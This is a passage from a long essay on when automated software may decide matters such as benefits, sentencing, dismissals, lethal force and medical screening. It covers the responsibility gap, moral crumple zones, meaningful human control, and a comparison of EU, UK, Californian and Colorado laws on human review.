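A family that the software wrongly refuses may want compensation, an explanation and someone to blame. The agency can promise compensation and an explanation whether a person or the software decided, but blame is harder to assign when the software did. We usually hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this is unfair if the machine learns, because they can't predict its behaviour even in principle. Society would then have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility can't bridge.

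Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the problem to war. If an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime, we might blame its designers, the commander who ordered its use or the weapon itself. But the designers built it to make its own choices, the commander could not foresee this choice, and punishing a machine makes little sense. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

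One reply is that people can be responsible for outcomes they couldn't individually predict. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. Similarly, an agency that uses software it knows is wrong in 2 percent of cases has accepted 20 wrong decisions in every 1,000, even though it can't say which they will be. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by pointing out that the chain of command already divides responsibility among many people. Other philosophers have suggested that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. That would give a court someone to punish, but it would be odd to blame an officer who did nothing wrong for a massacre.

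These replies cover foreseeable errors better than surprising ones. They also depend on someone being able to hold the responsible organisation to account. Matthias says in The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap now means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

Having a person approve each decision and take the blame if it is wrong is a simple but flawed remedy, because that person can become a "moral crumple zone" (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

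One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

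The same thing happened in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software did not recognise her as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic braking that would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's system disabled this feature while driving. Soon after, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver, who had been looking down, might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable.

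Elish doesn't claim that operators are always blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press reports focused on the manufacturer and its software. The technicians had no way to know the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had worked for months before the story became public. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news at once and she seems to have been able to prevent it.

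The Nevada referee would be exposed to blame in this way, because her signature makes it look as if she could have stopped a bad ruling. If she had neither the time to check the ruling nor the freedom to reject it, blaming her is unfair. It also doesn't help the next claimant, because the agency can replace her and keep the five-minute limit.

### Control without approving each case

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. It is meant to specify what a person must contribute beyond being present, since someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on isn't in control in any useful sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for it, based on a philosophical account of when people are responsible for their own actions.

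The first is **tracking**. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, it should behave differently. One example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did this very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

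Software that refuses housing benefit can fail in the same way. If it relies on postcodes because most applicants from certain areas are ineligible, it may be right 98 percent of the time without responding to the legal grounds for refusal. An accuracy test would not reveal this. To check for tracking, the agency could change one fact at a time in old files and see whether the decision changes with the applicant's income but not with her postcode.

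**Tracing**, the second condition, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only commanders answer for its use, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone has followed the procedure.

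Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. Some critics of autonomous weapons believe that an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Others think a commander need only follow an established procedure, such as NATO's, when choosing the target and the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can be in control from a distance and well in advance, but they doubt that today's procedures are enough. Before each use, a commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether the enemy could hack it, whether someone could switch it off in time and whether civilians are nearby.

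A designer can also make tracking easier by simplifying the surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists can't enter. The benefit agency could likewise let the software decide only applications from people with one employer and a standard lease.

The agency could therefore meet both conditions without anyone approving each application, provided an official knows how the software fails, has the power to stop it and accepts responsibility for its errors. This addresses the responsibility gap better than a hurried referee would. But control doesn't guarantee good decisions. A commander who knows that a weapon can't recognise civilians and uses it for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason. Nor does such control give applicants a hearing, because an official responsible for 100,000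 decisions may understand the error rate but be unable to explain a particular refusal.

### Officials who can refuse an order

If a government orders its benefit agency to stop payments in districts that voted for the opposition, 500 caseworkers have to carry out the order. Some will object or delay, and one may call a journalist. If software makes the payments, the government may need only one engineer to change a rule. Greater accuracy makes this worse, because the software will carry out an unjust order more completely.

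Such refusals are rare but can matter a great deal. On the night of November 9, 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer on duty at a border crossing in East Berlin, let the crowd through without orders. A gate controlled by software would have stayed shut until someone in charge decided to open it.

Huq takes the worry about power seriously. Machine learning needs a lot of data and computing, so he expects it to benefit governments and large companies that are already more powerful than the people they deal with. Machine learning also makes each decision cheaper, which tends to increase the number of decisions. An official with some discretion limits lawmakers' power to settle the law's meaning completely, and lets the law adapt to cases they did not foresee.

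However, he doesn't think an individual right would solve the problem. Scattered people, many of them vulnerable, would have to use it against the institution they rely on. He points to half a century of American experience with the rights of criminal suspects, in which the state often found other ways to get what it wanted. He would prefer to break up concentrations of power directly.

Officials also refuse just orders. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky stopped issuing marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Software would have kept issuing them. The power to refuse is most valuable when the people giving orders can't be trusted, but it does the most harm in the hands of untrustworthy officials.

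A government could keep much of this protection in benefits decisions without having a caseworker review each file. It could publish every change to the rules, require officials in two separate departments to sign it, and allow a court to suspend it. Such checks are harder to arrange for orders to use force, because those orders may take effect before a court can meet.

### The price of insisting on a person

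Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment, which found such pipes far less often. The households whose defective pipes went undetected were harmed by that decision, and some of them may have supported it.

In other cases the victims have no say. Huq cites a study of people arrested for domestic violence, in which about 20 percent of those whom judges released reoffended. The study estimated that following a machine's forecasts could lower this to 10 percent, or about 100 fewer reoffenders for every 1,000 people released. The police can identify those people's victims only after the offence. Someone who still wants judges to decide has to explain to these victims why the defendant's interest in a human decision mattered more than their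 safety.

One way to test whether we prefer human decisions only because we are used to them is to imagine that accurate software had always decided who got housing benefit. A minister then proposes to replace it with officials. They would make more than twice as many mistakes, the outcome would depend on which official was on duty, and some of them would dislike foreigners. Few people would be persuaded by the promise that they could talk to one of these officials.

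Bias is also a reason to use the machine, at least if the agency looks for it. An agency that finds a bias in its software can correct it for everyone at once, while it would have to retrain or replace biased officials one by one. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that bad human decisions don't justify automated ones, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of errors leaves out. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't show that an overworked official takes those considerations into account.

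It is also hard to be sure that the machine makes fewer mistakes. A court can see whether the people it releases offend again, but not what the people it detains would have done. If judges detain some defendants for threats made in the courtroom, software that has no data on the threats may appear to forecast better than it would in use. Huq notes that critics doubt whether anyone can predict an individual's violence at all. A court should therefore ask for better evidence than a comparison with old records before it relies on the 10 percent figure.

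### Criminal sentencing

A judge passing sentence has to consider how likely the offender is to reoffend, and later events can show whether that forecast was good. She also has to decide what the punishment is for and how much of it the crime deserves. No later event can show whether a four-year sentence was right, so a machine can't be more accurate at this part of the job. Huq agrees that machines aren't suited to decisions with an ethical element, which rules them out for much of what courts do, but he defends using them for the predictions that courts rely on in bail and sentencing.

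Even so, the record of human sentencing is poor. Until 2005, federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. The Supreme Court then made them advisory. One study he cites found that differences between judges doubled after the change, and that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could spend six more months in prison. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. Probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate.

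Six months in prison is a lot to suffer for bad luck, and a hearing does little for a defendant if the result depends mostly on who conducts it. But a sentencing table that gave every shoplifter ten years would be consistent and still unjust. Whoever writes a sentencing table has to decide what punishment is for, and should do so in public, where voters can object.

A reasonable division of labor would have software estimate the risk and show the range of sentences in similar cases, while a judge hears the defendant, decides the sentence, and explains any departure from the range. In *Loomis*, a case about the risk tool COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely outside prison. The judge therefore keeps the legal power to decide, but the score may still anchor her judgment unless she writes down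 a provisional sentence before seeing it.

Deciding whether someone is guilty raises another objection to relying on accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people attended a concert and 950 of them climbed the fence without paying. If the police charge one of them at random, she is 95 percent likely to be guilty, yet most people would object to convicting her on that basis. The evidence would be the same if she had bought a ticket. Huq accepts that such statistics are less suitable for judging past conduct than for making predictions, because people have no reason to obey the law if they face the same punishment either way. But the objection applies equally to a judge and a machine if they rely on the statistic. Software that recognised her climbing the fence in a video would avoid the objection, because its evidence would depend on what she did.

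### Lethal force

One common objection to autonomous weapons is that they can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, or judge whether an attack would do too much harm for its military value. Better machines might remove this objection. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly killed civilians in 2 percent of its attacks, compared with 5 percent for frightened and exhausted soldiers. The case for allowing the weapon would then be at its strongest, because if only soldiers were allowed to attack, civilians would die who would otherwise have lived.

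A woman having a mammogram in Córdoba could prefer the AI strategy before she knew whether it would help or harm her. Similarly, a civilian near the front could prefer the more accurate weapon, provided that the number of attacks stays the same. But it is easier to decide to use a weapon that puts no soldiers at risk. If an army replaces 100 attacks by soldiers with 300 by machines, the number of attacks that wrongly kill civilians rises from five to six, despite the lower error rate. Huq makes a similar point about drones and says there might be an obligation to keep a person involved if this limited drone use without seriously harming the war effort.

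Other objections don't depend on how many people die. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that letting machines choose human targets is morally problematic because it fails to respect enemy soldiers, or even disrespects them. A reply also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016) says that widely accepted weapons are no different, because an artillery crew firing at a map reference ten miles away doesn't consider the humanity of the people there either. Other philosophers have argued that moral reasoning can't be reduced to rules and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this argument and Sparrow's responsibility gap, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

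The comparison with artillery is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful, but it doesn't prove that they are acceptable, since it could equally be a reason to restrict artillery. It also leaves out that a soldier who sees the enemy can accept a surrender. A man who raises his hands is asking to be heard and shown mercy, and someone has to be able to respond. A machine might learn to recognise the gesture, but mercy involves more than recognising that he no longer poses a threat.

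Governments and humanitarian organisations have set different limits on autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Most new autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user can't sufficiently predict, and restrict the others.

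A ship's missile defence is acceptable under both the American directive and the Red Cross's position. It has seconds to act, its targets are objects, and its crew can know what it will fire at before switching it on. Under the tracking and tracing conditions, people can control it without approving each shot. The two positions differ on weapons that choose people as targets. The directive allows them if they pass review, while the Red Cross would ban them even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

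The Red Cross has the better case here, mainly because of how such weapons would affect political power. Rulers have to take into account that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army of accurate, obedient machines would remove that constraint. If those machines reliably spared civilians in wartime, the ban could lead to more deaths, and its supporters should admit this. But even an army that would use them well can't guarantee who will command them in ten years.

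### Coercion, irreversibility and contested values

The objections are stronger for sentencing and lethal force because the state is using coercion. The person affected can't decline the decision or go elsewhere, whereas a patient who distrusts a hospital's AI can often ask for another doctor. Someone who can't refuse or leave has a stronger claim to a hearing, and there is a greater risk that those in power will misuse the system.

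A hearing after a decision is often a good substitute for one beforehand, but only if the harm can be undone. If software wrongly imposes a parking fine, an official can listen to the driver next week and refund the money. Nobody can give back two years in prison or a lost life. Where harm is permanent, the person who can respond has to be involved before the system acts, even if this slows the process.

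A machine's greater accuracy matters less when people disagree about what a decision should achieve. Everyone in a breast screening programme wants to find dangerous cancers without alarming healthy women, although they may disagree about how to balance the two. People disagree much more deeply about whether prison should punish, deter or reform. Software can apply an answer to that question but can't show that the answer is correct, and people who have to live with it should be able to argue with whoever chose it.

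A parking fine is coercive but reversible, and the rule is usually clear, so a machine may impose it if the driver can appeal to a person. The harm from a missed tumour may be irreversible, but screening is voluntary and its purpose is widely shared, so accuracy should matter most. Taking a child from her parents is coercive and may be irreversible, and the standard for doing so is often unclear or disputed. Software may help the court assess the danger, but a judge should hear the family and decide, even if the software's forecasts are more accurate than the judge's.

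## Where does the law draw the line?

Most laws on automated decisions attach duties to important decisions made by a machine, and few list cases that only a person may decide. These laws therefore need a test for whether a person or a machine made the decision. The tests mostly give the same result for a refusal that no person saw and for a decision an official made without software. They differ when software recommends a decision and a person signs it.

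### "Solely automated": the European Union and Britain

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit has legal effects, and the regulation's preamble gives automatic refusals of online credit as another example.

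An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

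The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having one calculate a score and another take the last step. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and said that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

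The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, it relied on the German court's statement that a low score led lenders to refuse "in almost all cases". It also worried that applicants would be left with a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation of the logic behind the score, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

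The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to invoke it. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring anyway, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The test in the SCHUFA ruling is how often people follow a score. That test makes sense for ensuring that an applicant gets an explanation of her score, which she needs whether or not the bank's staff read her file. It is less useful for finding out whether anyone reviewed her application, because a high rate of agreement can't show whether staff checked the score.

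Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make most such decisions, provided they tell the person affected and let her respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data still need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The legal charity Public Law Project objected that, except where sensitive data is involved, the reform removes people's right to have a human meaningfully involved when computers make significant decisions about them.

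The act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers may specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, began consulting on new guidance on March 31, 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, says review must be "more than a token gesture" and adds that many decisions outside these rules still need human review under other laws.

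Britain's intelligence services have a much looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. So a decision falls outside that rule if an officer could have stepped in, even if the officer never looked at it.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 by rewording it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the new text, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then automate its lending more confidently. This proposal is separate from the changes to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

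### "Substantially replaces": California's privacy rules

The *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) from California's privacy agency, the CPPA, covered software whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision, such as a score the reviewer used as a primary factor. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

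According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rules set three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the decision counts as automated, even if a person signed it.

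The privacy group EPIC (2025) criticised the narrower definition for ignoring tools that assist people without fully replacing them, since people tend to over-rely on such tools. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency also deleted a requirement for businesses to evaluate the need for human involvement as part of their mandatory risk assessments.

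The rules apply to decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare. They don't prohibit automation, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. A business must tell people that it uses the software and, on request, explain how the software reached its output and what part a person played. It must also let people opt out, unless they can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. For hiring and admissions, it doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the software works as intended and doesn't discriminate, according to Alston & Bird (2025) and Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025). The rules took effect in January 2026, but the duties for automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027 (DLA Piper, 2025).

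### "Materially influences": Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. It applies whether or not a person was involved. It therefore covers a ranked list that determines which files a person opens, while the European and Californian privacy tests may miss such a list.

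The law firm ZwillGen notes that, unlike California's rules, the act has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviewed. A company might still argue that the software had no material influence if someone examined every output and the underlying information before forming an independent judgment. The act is narrower than the Colorado law it replaces, which covered outputs merely capable of altering a decision.

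A company has to give notice before it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision is adverse, the company has 30 days to explain it and the software's role. The person affected may then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the act defines in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and understand the software's limits and the main factors behind its output. She must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

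However, the company must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act exempts medical devices overseen by the FDA, and most healthcare organisations except when they act as employers. It also treats insurers covered by a separate Colorado statute as already compliant in their insurance business. The act would therefore often not apply to the mammograms and insurance claims discussed in earlier sections.

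The act covers decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by then. Draft rules have been published. A court order limits enforcement, so companies might not face penalties as soon as their duties begin.

### "Relies solely" and "primarily relies": dismissals in California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a California bill on automated management, in October 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. He signed its successor, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it the first such law in the country.

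California's *SB 947* bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker (cut off access to the app through which the worker gets work). If the employer relies primarily on the system, a human reviewer must conduct an independent investigation and compile information that supports the decision. A legislative analysis of the bill, written before the final vote, lists personnel files, the worker's output, managers' evaluations, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible support.

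The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on software, and the worker may request the data and supporting evidence. The duties begin on July 1, 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

Under the privacy rules, a reviewer can study the score, find it plausible and approve the dismissal. SB 947's corroboration rule also requires her to look for evidence that doesn't come from the score. This should make her errors more independent of the machine's, but managers' evaluations and peer reviews have their own biases. A supervisor who dislikes the worker can easily provide evidence that seems to support a faulty score.

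### Health-plan refusals and the EU AI Act

Some laws avoid the question of who decided by specifying who must decide. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional decide that care is not medically necessary. Health plans may use software, but the software may not refuse, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Since July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

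Both laws allow insurers to let software approve requests, as Medicare's WISeR model does. Neither sets a minimum time for a review. A medical director who handles 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which might be enough to spot a missing form but not to understand a complicated illness.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The uses that the act classes as high-risk include hiring, dismissal, credit scoring, public benefits and many medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. The act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

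A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Both people see the match the software proposed, so they may make the same mistakes, in which case the second check adds little. EU or national law may waive the two-person requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if it considers it disproportionate, although mistakes in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation.

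These duties were to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law has postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Scope | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision, or a score on which someone else draws strongly | Don't automate unless a contract, law or consent allows it | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |
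| UK, Articles 22A–22D | No meaningful human involvement | Inform the person, hear her, and let her contest the result and obtain human intervention | Much the same as the GDPR | February 5, 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Software replaces or substantially replaces a person's decision | Notice, access, and usually an opt-out or human appeal | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare | January 1, 2027 |
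| Colorado SB 26-189 | The output materially influences the decision | Notice, an explanation, and human review on request | Similar fields, plus insurance and public benefits, with broad exemptions | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 947 | The employer relies solely or primarily on software | No sole reliance; otherwise an independent investigation | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | July 1, 2027 |
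| California SB 1120 | A decision that care isn't medically necessary | A licensed professional decides | Health plans and insurers | January 1, 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A refusal based on medical necessity | The medical director reviews it individually | Health insurers | July 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system | Design for effective oversight; two people verify biometric matches | Listed uses and regulated products | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |

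### One dismissal under the different tests

Suppose a company uses the same software in warehouses in Lyon, Leeds, Los Angeles and Denver. The software counts the parcels each worker scans and recommends dismissing anyone who misses the target for four weeks. In each city, it recommends dismissing a good worker because her faulty scanner failed to record many of her parcels.

The manager might approve 40 dismissals in 20 minutes without opening a file. She might instead spend ten minutes on this worker's file, including the attendance record and past warnings, and then agree with the software. Or the software might only rank the workers, leaving the manager to interview the ten slowest and decide mainly on what she learns. If all the laws are in force, the tests would probably apply to these three cases as follows.

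| | Approves unread | Reads the file and agrees | Interviews the lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon: solely automated | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Leeds: no meaningful human involvement | Allowed with safeguards | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Los Angeles: substantially replaces | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal | Not covered | Not covered |
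| Denver: materially influences | Notice, explanation, and review on request | The same, if the score affected the outcome | The same, if the ranking affected the outcome |
| Los Angeles: relies solely or primarily | Forbidden | Independent investigation, if she relied mainly on the score | Probably not covered |

The second entry for Lyon is uncertain. If the manager reads the files but still agrees with the score almost every time, a court could apply the reasoning in SCHUFA and treat the score as the decision. But SCHUFA involved two separate companies, while the software and the manager here belong to the same one.

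The laws also differ in how likely anyone is to discover the faulty scanner. SB 947 gives the worker in Los Angeles the best chance, because a reviewer has to look for other evidence before she is dismissed. A reviewer who asks the shift supervisor about the missing parcels will probably hear about the scanner. The worker in Denver may have to wait 30 days for an explanation before she can request a review, and by then she may have lost a month's wages. The Colorado act doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the manager who dismissed her.

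In Lyon and Leeds, the manager's ten minutes with the file may be enough to take the case outside the rules on automated decisions, even though the manager never found out about the scanner. The worker might still have a claim under ordinary employment law. France requires a real and serious reason for a dismissal, and Britain lets many workers challenge an unfair one. Employers in California and Colorado can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. SB 947 therefore protects a worker more from being dismissed over a score than from being dismissed on a manager's whim, and an employer that can't corroborate a score may be tempted to dismiss her without mentioning the score.

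If she had been applying for a job, SB 947 would not have protected her. In Los Angeles, the company could have refused her an opt-out, as long as its hiring software worked as intended and didn't discriminate.

### Whether the rules reach the unread recommendation

On paper, all these tests except the one for Britain's intelligence services cover cases where someone approves a recommendation without reading it. This improves on rules that require only a signature. But the company usually decides for itself whether its manager's review was good enough, and a worker who receives a signed letter can't tell if the manager spent only 30 seconds on her case.

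California's privacy rules make this problem worse because they no longer require a company to give people notice, access or an appeal once it adds a qualifying reviewer. Suppose software rejects 1,000 rental applications and 50 of the rejections are wrong. If a reviewer who meets the legal test catches only ten of the errors, 40 applicants are wrongly turned away with no right to appeal under the rules. If the landlord instead lets the software decide and offers an appeal, perhaps 25 of the 50 will appeal and 20 will succeed, which leaves 30 wrongly turned away. The landlord would therefore wrongly reject more people by using the weak review that exempts it from these requirements.

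Colorado avoids this by also giving rights to people whose applications a person reviewed. But companies with careful reviewers then have nearly the same duties as companies with careless ones, so the act gives companies less reason to improve the first review.

### Whether anyone can audit "meaningful"

An auditor can use documents to check whether a reviewer met some parts of these definitions. Training records, job descriptions and software permissions show whether she was trained, had the authority to change the decision, and could open the file. It is much harder to show that she analysed the output or didn't default to it. As the experiments on human approval showed, a person can have training and authority and still miss most errors.

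In practice, a lot depends on who has to prove that a human review was meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. A company that might have to convince a court has good reason to record what its reviewers read, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the software.

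Colorado's act gives companies less reason to keep such evidence. They must keep records for three years, but the act's examples, such as version numbers and change logs, are about the software. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties, and usually must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week. That isn't enough time to examine many reviews. SB 947 should be easier to enforce, because its reviewer must produce evidence that the worker can request and challenge. An earlier version of the legislative analysis also described enforcement through civil lawsuits.

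None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate. Regulators could audit whether review is "meaningful" much more easily if they asked companies to plant known errors and report how many their reviewers stop. British ministers could probably do this by regulation, since they have the power to say what counts as meaningful human involvement. Small employers might make too few decisions for a reliable catch rate, so regulators would have to rely on their time records and a sample of their files.

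### Automation that would help the person concerned

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. A benefit office that wanted software to approve clear applications within minutes would need a law authorising it, even though few applicants would ask for a person to decide. This is less restrictive than it sounds because the article allows exceptions. Germany, for example, lets public authorities fully automate decisions where a legal provision allows it and the official would have no discretion.

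Most of the newer rules restrict only decisions that hurt someone. Colorado's right to review applies only after an adverse outcome, SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, and the health-insurance laws let only clinicians issue refusals. Britain's police rules apply only to significant decisions with adverse effects. Organisations can therefore speed up approvals, but, as with WISeR, nobody has to look for wrong approvals.

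Even a rule about refusals can hurt the patients it protects if the human reviewers make more mistakes than the software. Suppose an insurer's software would wrongly refuse 20 of 1,000 patients, while its doctors, reading the files themselves, would wrongly refuse 50. A law that makes the doctors decide every refusal could leave 30 more patients wrongly refused. The insurer can follow the law and avoid this harm by letting the software approve requests and sending only its proposed refusals to the doctors. The doctors could then overturn some of the 20 wrongful refusals but couldn't add any, so at most 20 patients would be wrongly refused. California and Arizona allow this arrangement.

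## How should a threshold be set, checked and withdrawn?

Laws on automated decisions rarely state how accurate software must be before it may act alone. An organisation that automates part of a review has to choose that standard itself, show that the software meets it, and decide in advance when people will go back to making the decisions. If it chooses the standard after seeing the software's results, it can usually find one that the software meets.

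### Defining the cases and measuring the people

The insurer should start by writing down which claims the software may decide, for example water damage under 500 euros on a standard home policy, with photographs and a repair quote. Everything else goes to a handler, including any claim the software can't classify. A narrow definition makes the later evidence more useful, since a low error rate on burst-pipe claims shows little about the error rate on theft claims.

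Companies often offer evidence from related tasks instead. Doctronic, an American health technology company, applied to Utah for permission to renew prescriptions by AI. Its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. The company's two founders also co-wrote the study.

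Next, the insurer has to measure how often its handlers make mistakes on the same kind of claim. It could have two experienced handlers each decide the same 2,000 closed claims again without seeing the original decisions, and have a third settle any disagreements. Without this step, it would be comparing the software with handlers it assumes never make mistakes.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* shows how much the comparison with people can change the result. The study used 114,229 past mammograms from one American health system, including 864 from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. An AI model, Mirai, gave each mammogram a risk score. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms that scored at or below a given threshold.

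| | Score limit of 0.20 | Score limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms left unread | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had missed too | 82 | 19 |
| Cancers missed only because nobody read the scan | 141 | 30 |
| Needless recalls avoided | 5,803 | 2,444 |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed in the other scans | 66 | 129 |

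At the higher limit, the rule would leave 223 cancers unread. Radiologists had missed 82 of those, so the rule would add 141 missed cancers. It would also spare 5,803 healthy women a recall.

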